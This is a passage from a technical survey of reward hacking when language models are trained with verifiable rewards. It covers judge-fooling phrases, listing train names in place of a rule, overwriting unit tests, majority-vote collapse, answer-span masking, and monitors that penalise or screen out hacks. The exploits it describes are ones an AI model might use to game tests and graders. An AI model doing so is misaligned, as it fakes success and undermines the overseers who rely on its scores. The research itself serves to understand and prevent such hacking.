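Several stock phrases could fool the judge, but nearly all of the policy's outputs came to be just one of them. This resembles the simplest case in Moya and colleagues' theory, where the more common of two accepted responses keeps becoming more common relative to the other. The policy probably often opened its solutions with this phrase from the start, so it only had to stop there.

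Policies also hack smaller judges. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that scored responses from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy filled its responses with brackets and HTML tags. In this case, a KL penalty did prevent the worst of the hacking.

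*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports 12 combinations of policy and judge in which the judge did not see the reference answer. None detectably improved accuracy on new problems. With the same recipe, rewards based on reference answers did improve the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy, so the judge caused the failure there. Those rewards did not improve a smaller policy's accuracy, so its results reveal little about the judge.

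Larger judges from the same family were fooled less deeply in these experiments, but this doesn't hold for every kind of hack. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters resisted stock phrases better than those with 32 and 72 billion. They suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut false positives sharply, which supports this explanation.

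### Listing labels instead of stating a rule

A checker that uses only exact logic can still reward the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must state a rule that explains the labels. A good rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gives every train the correct label.

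A response can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. This enumeration shortcut, which Gupta and Joshi report, works on every puzzle. Some responses make the list look like a rule by using a condition that is true only of particular named cars.

Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, using the standard OLMo-3 recipe. They also recorded a stricter measure, whether each response still worked after they renamed the trains and cars, which distinguishes a genuine rule from a list of names. The reward and the stricter measure rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the stricter measure levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. A second run with the stricter measure as its reward showed no such gap, so the looser checker caused the shortcut.

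True performance stalled in this run but did not collapse, so the run wouldn't count as reward hacking under the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

The same test on finished models gives weaker evidence about training. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut in none of 1,000 puzzles at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. None of the models trained without RLVR used it. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, and Helff and colleagues mark their classification of its models as presumed.

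OLMo's models are more informative because their training is public. The 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3, both trained with RLVR, never used the shortcut. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, used it 13 times in 1,000. Helff and colleagues conclude that continued training discovers and reinforces shortcuts. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the count is too small to establish it, especially since the two 32B models also differ in ability. OLMo-3.1 solved 81% of the easiest puzzles, while OLMo-3 solved 99%.

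Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that hacking develops on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn a reward.

### Wrong programs that pass a short test suite

Leaky code tests led to a very different result. Zhang, whose audit covered the MBPP tests, registered a plan in advance and then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with rewards from either the original tests or the extra tests in MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, five random seeds and 400 GRPO steps.

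The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the runs with the extra tests. Zhang then scored both on new tasks using the extra tests, and the runs with the original tests were 0.20 points less accurate, with an interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The short original tests had inflated the measured reward without detectably reducing the policy's ability.

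The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang's plan set as the largest acceptable loss. However, training improved accuracy on new tasks by only about two to three points in either set of runs, so a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the gain.

False positives did not spread during training, making up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. To test whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang ran 800-step experiments with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, using three seeds each. The share of false positives did not grow in either model. The deepseek result is stronger evidence, because the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. Zhang did not extend the Qwen runs, which produced the 8.37-point figure.

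The policy had many chances to learn from the checker's errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. On the tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of accepted programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Zhang concludes that the short tests selected errors that the model already made and didn't teach it new ones. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on nine of the eleven most persistent flaws. For the flaw that produced the most false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another, which would be unexpected if the policy had learned a single exploit. A search for signs of deliberate hacks, such as stored answers, found none. Zhang also cites a 2026 study by Zhou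 in which picking the best-scoring of several responses from an unchanged model reproduced the inflation that training against a judge had caused.

The results probably differ from those of the mathematics runs because each flaw in the tests can be exploited on fewer problems. A lone bracket can earn a reward on any mathematics problem, but a program that mishandles negative numbers passes only when the tests omit them. Rewards for incorrect programs are spread across many unrelated mistakes.

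Moya and colleagues' equation suggests a second reason. Both of its terms depend on the difference between the weight change that favours hacks and the one that favours correct responses. A program with one bug resembles a correct program, so the two changes are nearly the same and the ratio of hacks to correct responses hardly moves. A lone bracket has almost nothing in common with a worked solution, so the two changes differ more and the ratio can change more.

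Leaky tests did not reliably slow learning on the tasks where they are weakest. On new tasks that the audit marked as leaky, the Qwen runs with the original tests ended 1.60 points behind those with the extra tests, but the deepseek-coder runs with the original tests ended 1.39 points ahead.

### Coding agents

MBPP tasks require only short functions, and the policy can't change the tests, but agents in a software environment have more to exploit. Helff and colleagues cite 2025 reports by the evaluation organisation METR and by Baker and colleagues that models trained with reinforcement learning had overwritten unit tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted assertions or ended programs early to get a passing result. These tricks work across many tasks, as the lone bracket does in mathematics.

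Task size may also matter. Zhang cites work on long agent tasks in which the verification gap widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. He also cites a study in which a policy exploited a scoring rubric more as training went on. Zhang's own results come from short tasks and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and he does not claim that they hold at larger scales.

Hacks of this kind may also do damage outside the tasks where they earn rewards. The main evidence is Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in its production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Zhang summarises it as showing that a model that learns to hack can become misaligned much more broadly. He adds that this result depends on cheating, which his own false positives lack because they read as honest attempts that happen to be wrong.

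### Benchmark gains under random rewards

Many reports of successful training rely on rising benchmark scores. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues showed that such a rise doesn't prove the reward was sound. They trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for incorrect answers also produced substantial gains, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts.

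*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards precisely, and Rad and colleagues' index $J$ gives a prediction for each.

| Reward | Rule | $J$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the response | 0 | Aimless drift |
| Inverted | 1 for wrong responses, 0 for correct ones | −1 | Wrong responses take over |
| Majority-incorrect | 1 for matching the model's most common answer where that answer is wrong | Below 0 | Wrong responses take over |

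With random rewards, every response in a group has the same chance of being rewarded, so its expected advantage is zero whatever it contains. The 21.4-point gain therefore can't have come from information in the reward, and researchers disagree about its source.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to this data contamination, in which case training only makes the model more likely to recall stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* claims to locate the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But its method assumes part of the conclusion, because it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model had learned to solve would also meet this test.

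Another explanation, which Zhang attributes to Shao and colleagues, is the clipping in GRPO's objective. With random rewards, updates that raise a token's probability are as likely as updates that lower it, and the two cancel out as long as the probability stays within the clipping limits. Beyond either limit, only the updates that move the probability back towards its starting value remain. The effect depends on that starting value, as these two cases with $\varepsilon=0.2$ show.

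| Initial probability | Upper limit | Lower limit | Effect of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 108%, out of reach | 72% | Can only push the probability up |
| 2% | 2.4% | 1.6% | Pushes it back from either side |

Tokens that are already likely therefore gain probability on average, and the policy becomes more certain of what it already tended to do. This can raise accuracy considerably without any new skill if the model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample. Before any training, Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model solved more than twice as many arithmetic problems when the sampling temperature was lowered.

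The clipping explanation is easy to test. Clipping never applies in a run that makes a single update per batch, as DeepSeekMath's did, so if the explanation is right, random rewards should bring no systematic gain in such a run.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its choices are spread, and doesn't draw on information in the reward. The researchers believe their training data is uncontaminated because none of it appears in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The list may be incomplete, so this is only moderate evidence against the first explanation. They also warn that a policy can become very certain of poor solutions, and that reducing entropy is no substitute for a genuine reward.

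The explanations are compatible, because clipping could make the policy more certain of answers it has memorised. Testing the model on problems written after its training data was collected would help to distinguish them. If memorisation explains the gain, there should be none on these problems, whereas greater certainty could still produce one.

Some gains under sound rewards also come from the policy becoming more certain. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* examined four runs in which accuracy on training problems rose early, and found that greater certainty accounted for most of the rise. The same was true when the rewards came from reference answers. The study therefore measured success on new problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so greater certainty alone does little to raise the score.

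Comparing two rewards is more informative than measuring one run's gain from its starting point. In Huang and colleagues' run with Math-Verify, Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6 to 80.0 on MATH-500. This 15.4-point gain is weak evidence for the checker by itself, because random rewards gave a related model a larger gain. The 2.3-point difference between their two unhacked runs is better evidence, because both used the same policy, problems and algorithm.

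## Masking parts of a response from the update

GRPO normally gives every token of a response the same advantage. A mask multiplies each token's term in the objective by $m_{i,t}$, which is 1 for tokens that take part in the update and 0 for the rest. The reward doesn't change, because the checker still reads the whole response. Researchers use "masking" for several procedures, most of which are unrelated to reward hacking.

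| What the mask leaves out | Problem it addresses | Aimed at reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Text inserted by a tool | Training the policy to imitate text it did not write | No |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | Penalising sound reasoning for its length | No |
| The less anomalous half of the tokens in responses that lose a majority vote | Penalising correct steps in failed responses | No |
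| The tokens of the final answer | Collapse onto a single answer under majority-vote rewards | Yes |

### Text inserted by tools

A search agent's responses contain text that the policy didn't write. When the policy issues a query, generation stops, a program pastes in the retrieved passages, and generation resumes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) masks these passages out of both the reward term and the KL penalty, as the earlier systems Search-R1 and ReSearch did. Without the mask, rewarding a correct answer would also train the policy to write the retrieved Wikipedia text.

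Other agents need similar masks. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) also leaves prompts and citation lists out of the update. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026), which trains a database agent, leaves out execution tokens and trains only on the reasoning. These masks can't prevent a hack, because everything the policy chose to write stays in the update.

### Truncated responses

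Training runs set a maximum response length and cut off anything longer. A truncated response usually has no final answer, so by default it is penalised. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, argues that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. One of its remedies, overlong filtering, masks every token of a truncated response. The aim is to remove a kind of false negative from the reward, not to prevent hacking.

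The mask helps most when the length limit is short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training in stages with rising limits. The mask helped clearly at 8,000 tokens and less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and did worse than no mask at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, likewise found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. At a short limit, many truncated responses would have reached the right answer with more room. A response still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is probably less likely to get there, so penalizing it is more often justified.

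The mask can also weaken the incentive to finish. Suppose a group of eight has two correct responses, three wrong ones and three truncated ones. Without the mask, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. With the mask, truncated responses are left out of the update, so the policy is penalised for finishing with a wrong answer but not for running past the limit.

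The overall effect depends on whether the group's mean still includes the truncated responses. If it does, the advantages of the five finished responses add up to +1.73, which still favours finishing. If it doesn't, they add up to zero.

Two studies found that responses grew longer under such a mask. *VL Norm* (2025) tried overlong filtering with a 3-billion-parameter model on a number game. The filter brought no benefit and produced the longest responses of any method tested, probably because overlong responses went unpenalised. *EasyPPO* (2026) describes a more extreme case in PPO, where filtering removed truncated responses from the training of both the policy and its value network. Reward among finished responses improved, but the share of truncated responses approached 100% and overall reward stayed low. The filter was meant to make the reward fairer, but the filtered objective measures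 success only among finished responses, so a policy can score well without solving more problems by finishing only when it is likely to be right.

*TTPO* (2026) masks individual tokens instead. It trains with majority votes and, in responses that disagree with the majority, penalises only the half of the tokens it scores as most anomalous. These tend to be unlikely tokens at points where the model was nearly certain of a different one. The mask is meant to avoid penalising correct steps in failed responses, so it selects tokens by their probability and doesn't single out the final answer.

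### How majority-vote rewards collapse

The mask designed to prevent reward hacking comes from work on training without reference answers. A majority-vote reward treats the most common answer in the group as correct. If that answer is wrong, every response that agrees with it is a false positive.

Early in training, a wrong majority may do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers varied widely, so few responses matched a wrong majority and most wrong responses still got a reward of 0. This protection disappears as the policy's answers become more alike. In another run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

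In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on problems from the MATH dataset with majority votes, and the model ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. The training reward rose from 1.35 to almost its maximum of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. In one of their examples, a model trained with majority votes correctly finds that a graph has vertical asymptotes at −2/3 and −1, adds them to get −5/3, and then answers 1.

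Ye and colleagues explain the collapse as a feedback loop. When one answer happens to get more votes than the others, GRPO makes its tokens more likely. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so the answer also becomes more likely on other problems and gets more votes there. Once every response gives this answer, all the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the policy away from it.

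They argue that the loop runs through the answer tokens because changing these incurs little KL penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of answering 1 from 2% to 98%. By the formula for $D_{i,t}$, the KL term for that token is about 2.9, so the penalty is only 0.015 with their $\beta$ of 0.005. If 200 reasoning tokens each moved as far, the total penalty would be 2.9. The policy can therefore win votes with a much smaller penalty by changing its answer than by changing its reasoning.

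### The masked objective

Ye and colleagues' method, Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), blocks the direct update to the answer tokens. In the notation used earlier, it maximises

$$J_{\text{OM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}m_{i,t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty. The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 0 for tokens inside the braces of `\boxed{}` and 1 for everything else. In `\boxed{16}`, for example, it covers the digits 16 but not the box command or the braces, so the update can still teach the policy to write a box. The digits also still determine the reward.

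This formula doesn't mask the KL penalty, but the version in Ye and colleagues' proofs does. An unmasked penalty would keep pulling the answer tokens towards the reference model, which could account for some of the stability.

The reward has two parts. The soft reward is the share of responses in the group that give the same answer, and the format reward adds 1 if the response contains a box the extractor can read. The example below compares the soft reward with an ordinary majority vote for a made-up group of eight responses to the earlier remainder problem, whose correct answer is 4. All eight have a readable box, so the format reward doesn't affect the advantages.

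| Answer | Responses | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Soft reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| 4 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.250 | −1.07 |
| 1 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

The soft reward penalises the more common minority answer less, but it still favours the wrong majority. The mask stops the +0.76 advantage from acting on the digits 16 inside the box, but the advantage still acts on the reasoning that produced them.

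Ye and colleagues add pairwise comparisons to make the vote more reliable. The policy sees two of its own solutions to a problem and writes only a short final answer. Eight responses make 56 ordered pairs, which add 56 votes to the eight original answers. Each response's soft reward is then its share of the 64 votes. An answer reached by luck should win few comparisons. When one of the two solutions was correct, the policy chose the correct answer about 90% of the time after the early part of training.

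The comparisons affect only the rewards, and training doesn't use them as extra responses. They raised the time per step from 54 to 75 seconds. Sampling 64 full responses without comparisons took 272 seconds per step and gave a slightly lower average score.

### Are the answer tokens the shortcut?

Ye and colleagues measured KL divergence from the reference model separately for the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens. Under majority voting, it rose sharply for the answer tokens and much more slowly for the reasoning tokens. With the mask, it stayed low for both.

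This is good evidence that the unmasked policy had learned to box answers regardless of its reasoning. If the reasoning had concluded that the answer was 1, the reference model, given the same text, would probably also have put 1 in the box, and the two models would have differed little at that point. A large difference means the trained policy writes answers that have low probability under the reference model given the same reasoning, as in the asymptote example.

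For the same reason, low divergence on the answer tokens can't show that the masked policy is safe. Before the box, a policy could add a short sentence saying that the answer is 1. The mask doesn't cover this sentence, so the update would reinforce it. The reference model would then assign high probability to copying 1 into the box, which would keep the divergence low.

Ye and colleagues claim to prove that the mask prevents collapse. They argue that a policy could force agreement through its reasoning only by changing a fixed share of the reasoning tokens, so the KL penalty would grow with the length of the response. One added sentence doesn't fit that assumption, because its penalty is the same however long the response is.

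The two halves of their theory also treat shared weights differently. In the proof that majority voting leads to collapse, making an answer more likely on one problem makes it more likely on all of them. The proof that the mask prevents collapse doesn't account for weights shared between the reasoning and the box. The number 1 uses the same output weights in both places, so reinforcing it in the reasoning could also raise its probability in the box.

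The experiments support the mask better than the proof does. Most importantly, the masked policy's accuracy on validation problems didn't collapse. Ye and colleagues also report that a measure of how consistent the reasoning was within each group stayed at zero throughout training, so the collapse had apparently not moved into the reasoning. An evaluator judged that the Qwen3-1.7B models' reasoning on AIME problems supported the answer in 80% of cases with OM-GRPO and 50% with majority voting.

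### Benchmark results

The main trials ran for six epochs (passes through the data) on 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 problems per step and eight responses per problem. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.96 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
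| Majority voting | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| OM-GRPO without the mask | 34.20 | 30.68 | 42.15 |
| OM-GRPO without pairwise comparisons | 34.34 | 30.87 | 42.40 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |
| Reference answers | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of training on reference answers for all three models. It beat majority voting by 2.55 points on the smallest model and 1.83 on the largest, but by only 0.29 on Llama.

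Comparing the full method with and without the mask best isolates the mask's effect, because nothing else differs. In that comparison, the mask added 0.99, 0.53 and 1.10 points. Ye and colleagues also credit the mask alone with a gain of 1.70 points on Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between majority voting and OM-GRPO without pairwise comparisons. But that version of OM-GRPO also appears to use the soft reward, so the gain may come from both changes.

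These differences understate the mask's effect over a complete run. For baselines that collapse late in training, Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the validation set. Choosing that checkpoint requires correct answers, which someone training without labels wouldn't have. A team that used the final majority-vote model could end up with one that answers 1 to everything. OM-GRPO's modest gain on the benchmarks is measured against majority voting stopped at its best checkpoint.

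Random rewards can also raise Qwen models' benchmark scores, so gains on these models need particular care. Ye and colleagues therefore tested the Qwen2.5-7B policies on three contests published after that model's release. Average accuracy was 3.25% with OM-GRPO, 2.19% with majority voting and 4.16% with reference answers. This ranking is encouraging, but all three scores are very low.

The researchers also tried test-time training, in which the policy trains on the benchmark problems themselves without their answers. They averaged two kinds of score, the accuracy of single responses and the chance that at least one of several responses is correct.

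| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.42 | 36.92 | 43.25 |
| Majority voting | 42.65 | 35.09 | 49.55 |
| OM-GRPO | 46.89 | 39.08 | 50.99 |

Majority voting left Llama worse than before training. On Qwen2.5-7B, OM-GRPO kept the answers more varied than majority voting did, but didn't make a typical answer better. Single-response accuracy averaged 46.8 with OM-GRPO and 46.9 with majority voting, while the chance of at least one correct response averaged 55.2 with OM-GRPO and 52.2 with majority voting.

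### Partial masks and ten epochs

To find out whether the answer tokens had to be left out entirely, Ye and colleagues gave them part of the usual weight.

| Weight of the reward on answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (full mask) | Stable |
| 0.25 | Stable, close to the full mask |
| 0.50 | Gradual decline |
| 0.75 | Rapid collapse |

Training was also stable when the answer tokens received only the format reward. Results worsen steadily as the weight rises, which is strong evidence that directly updating the answer tokens drives the collapse.

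The result at 0.25 is harder to explain. If the feedback loop works as the theory describes, a smaller weight should only slow it, unless something else, such as the KL penalty, outweighs it. The run may have been too short to show a slow decline, so a weight of 0.25 isn't necessarily safe in longer training.

Ye and colleagues also extended training to ten epochs, about 580 steps at their batch size. Majority voting ended with near-zero accuracy, and two other methods that train without reference answers also degenerated. OM-GRPO stayed close to the run with reference answers. Removing only the mask brought the collapse back, so the soft reward and pairwise comparisons were not enough to prevent it.

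In the collapsed majority-vote run, the overall KL divergence was low. The answer makes up only a few tokens of each response, so even a large change there has little effect on the total. An engineer watching only the overall KL curve could miss a collapse that a separate curve for answer tokens would reveal.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, degraded more slowly over ten epochs.

| Validation accuracy | Majority voting | OM-GRPO |
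|---|---|---|
| At the start | 76.31% | 76.37% |
| At its peak | 79.77% | 80.58% |
| At the end | 75.09% | 80.25% |

With majority voting, the model lost its entire gain and finished slightly below its starting point, while with the mask it lost only 0.33 points from its peak.

Gupta and Joshi nevertheless count OM-GRPO among the methods that delay collapse. Ye and colleagues saw no collapse under the mask in 580 steps, but that may not be long enough to rule one out. In one study covered by the survey, every reward that came from the model itself eventually led to collapse, which took roughly 1,000 steps in the most stable settings. That study may have used a different batch size, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.

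### Side effects of unequal token weights

A mask gives some tokens a weight of zero, and unequal token weights can destabilise training by themselves. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training systems usually sample responses with one program and update the model with another, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token.

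Dong and colleagues changed the weight of tokens that the policy had given a probability below 10%. Raising it by just 20% made the two programs' probabilities diverge, and performance declined irreversibly. Lowering the weight also made them diverge, but random weights that averaged 1 did not, so the harm came from systematically raising or lowering the weight of one type of token.

An answer mask systematically excludes one type of token, but it covers far fewer tokens, and Dong and colleagues didn't test one. The drift was much smaller in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token. Ye and colleagues tested only dense models, so their results don't show whether the mask is safe for mixture-of-experts models.

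### Exploits outside the answer

Majority voting is unusual in that the policy can raise its reward on every problem by changing only its answer tokens. This mostly fails with reference answers, because answering 1 everywhere earns a reward only on problems whose answer is 1. The exploits of answer-checking rewards described so far usually depend on other parts of the response.

A response can box every number from 0 to 20 to exploit an extractor that accepts any matching box. The mask covers the 21 numbers but not the box commands and braces around them, so training still reinforces writing one box after another. A language model needs little additional training to fill those boxes with the numbers from 0 to 20.

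Other exploits occur outside the answer span. When Zhao and colleagues' policy wrote only "Thought Process:", there was no box to mask, so the whole response would have stayed in the update. Egashira and colleagues' trigger word "python" appeared in the reasoning, which the mask doesn't cover.

For code, masking the answer span removes nearly everything the policy could learn from if the span is the whole program. If the span is smaller, the function that replaces the tests probably lies outside it and so stays unmasked.

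The mask is also unlikely to help when the reasoning itself leads to an answer that the checker wrongly accepts. Suppose the checker has a loose tolerance, and the policy learns to round a large integer instead of calculating it exactly. The final digits are masked, but the update still reinforces the decision to round, which determines those digits. Similarly, when invalid steps lead to a correct number, they get the same positive advantage as they would without the mask.

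As an alternative to the mask, Ye and colleagues trained with three process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of its final answer. All three runs collapsed within about 40 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero in two of them. Exploits can therefore develop quickly when the reward depends on the reasoning tokens, which an answer mask leaves in the update.

The same limits apply when the majority is wrong. If most responses make the same mistake, OM-GRPO reinforces the reasoning behind it. Ye and colleagues point out that, of 3,795 problems on which all eight of the policy's first attempts failed, about 65% had at least one correct response by the end of training. This shows that early failure needn't be permanent, but the count is cumulative, so it would rise with repeated sampling even if the policy hadn't improved. The figure also doesn't show what happens when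 one mistake dominates the votes.

The mask might work better against an exploit that is entirely in the answer, such as a fixed string that a faulty checker accepts on every problem. The closest evidence comes from a writing task in which Ye and colleagues rewarded the policy for being certain of its answer. Without the mask, the policy learned to give three dots as its answer to nearly every prompt. With the mask, its score fell at first but later recovered, and its final average was 4.04, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked policy at its last checkpoint before collapse. This exploit also arose without reference answers, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen with them.

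No published trial appears to have tested answer-span masking with reference answers and an extractor that the policy can exploit. Gupta and Joshi list seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, and OM-GRPO is not among them. The masked update is the same whether an accepted response is correct or a hack, so there is no theoretical reason to expect masking to reliably separate the two.

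A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a model that sometimes lists several boxed answers and train it with reference answers and the any-box rule, both with and without the mask. They would then compare how many responses list several answers and how accurate the runs are under a stricter extractor. They should also include masked and unmasked runs with a sound checker, because the mask could slow learning even when there is nothing to exploit.

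## Dropping or penalising whole responses

Masking the answer span leaves the reasoning in the update, so it can't stop hacks outside the answer. Dropping or penalising the whole response avoids this problem, but it requires a monitor, which is a rule, classifier or model that flags suspected hacks during training. The choice between dropping and penalising a flagged response affects every response in the group, because GRPO calculates their advantages together.

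### Zeroing, dropping and resetting

Suppose a monitor flags the list of boxes in the earlier group of eight, which also has two correct responses and five wrong ones. The last column shows what happens to a correct response if the monitor flags it by mistake along with the hack.

| Treatment of flagged responses | Correct | Hack | Wrong | Correct but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | – |
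| Advantage set to 0 after normalisation | +1.29 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Dropped before normalisation | +1.58 | left out | −0.63 | left out |
| Reward reset to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Reward reset to −1 | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 | −1.46 |

Setting a hacked response's advantage to zero stops that response from being reinforced, but its reward still raises the group's mean, so correct responses get an advantage of only +1.29. Dropping the hacked response before normalisation removes this effect too, and the remaining seven responses get the same advantages as an ordinary group of seven.

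Unlike these two treatments, resetting the hack's reward to 0 pushes the policy away from the hack. It also gives the whole group the advantages it would have had if the checker had rejected the hack. This difference mattered in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, where Li and colleagues' audits suppressed hacking when the update used a "reflected" penalty to push the policy away from caught hacks instead of merely zeroing them.

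Dropping hacked responses can even make them more common for a while. In a policy with one adjustable score for each kind of response (correct, wrong and hacked), dropping the hack leaves its score unchanged, while the correct score rises and the wrong score falls by the same amount. Wrong responses are more common than correct ones at first, so they lose more probability than correct responses gain, and the hack's probability rises. It falls only once correct responses outnumber wrong ones. Resetting the hack's reward to 0 instead makes the initial rise about a third as large.

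Stronger penalties do more harm when a correct response is flagged by mistake. The response loses its reinforcement if its advantage is zeroed or it is dropped, but resetting its reward to 0 makes it less likely. A reward of −1 also changes the other responses' advantages. Two flagged responses pull the group's mean below zero, so the five ordinary wrong responses each get an advantage of +0.21 and training reinforces them.

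False flags do the most harm on hard problems. If only one of eight responses is accepted and the monitor flags it even though it is correct, dropping it or resetting its reward to 0 leaves the group with equal rewards and no learning signal. Resetting its reward to −1 gives the correct response an advantage of −2.65.

### Filters for groups with equal rewards

DAPO's group filter also removes responses, but it does so to avoid wasting space in the batch. It discards groups in which every response has the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the checker is correct.

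This filter makes training more efficient but doesn't target hacks. It discards a group of eight hacks but keeps a group with one hack and seven failures, in which the hack gets an advantage of +2.65. Filling the batch with mixed groups may therefore give a newly discovered hack a larger share of the update.

### Penalties and screening in the LeetCode environment

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which introduced the LeetCode environment, compared penalising flagged responses with screening them out. In that environment, a response earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code. The penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged response, so a hack scores 0.5, the same as a correctly formatted failed attempt. Screening drops flagged responses before normalisation. Each combination of monitor and treatment ran for 200 steps with three random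 seeds.

With a monitor that used the true labels, the hacking rate on test problems was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, compared with 79% without a defence. Models trained with either defence also solved more problems than models trained in an environment without the flaw, which the researchers didn't expect and couldn't fully explain.

Hacking gradually increased under screening even though the monitor removed every hack. The monitor didn't flag responses that solved the problem but also replaced the test function, so training kept reinforcing them. Replacing the function became more common, and some responses that did so had no working solution.

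The gap between the treatments was larger with realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input. It was about 80% accurate during training with the penalty, and none of those three runs learned to hack, compared with one of three with screening. The other monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge, caught 85–95% of hacks but was only about 50% accurate overall because it also flagged many honest responses. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack. With either treatment, the policy learned much less about programming when the judge was the monitor.

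Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, though these counts are rough because each combination had only three seeds. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than those trained with the penalty (interval 0.3 to 4.3), probably because a false flag under screening removes an honest response without training the model against it.

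Screening is fragile, as a simplified group of 16 responses shows. In this example, the policy can't solve the problem, ten responses are hacks, and the monitor flags nine of them and nothing else. Screening leaves one accepted hack and six failures, so that hack gets an advantage of +2.45. With the penalty, the missed hack gets +3.87, but the nine caught hacks get −0.26 each, so hacks receive a total of +1.55. The caught hacks offset part of the reinforcement only if they stay in the group. As screening removes more of a batch, the few hacks it misses have more influence on the update. This happened in a run where the monitor came to flag more than half of all responses.

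### How large the penalty must be

The total of +1.55 is still positive, so a penalty that only cancels the reward can also fail. In one run with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the policy learned to hack despite the penalty. A hack earned 0.5 points when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't. The average was 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt.

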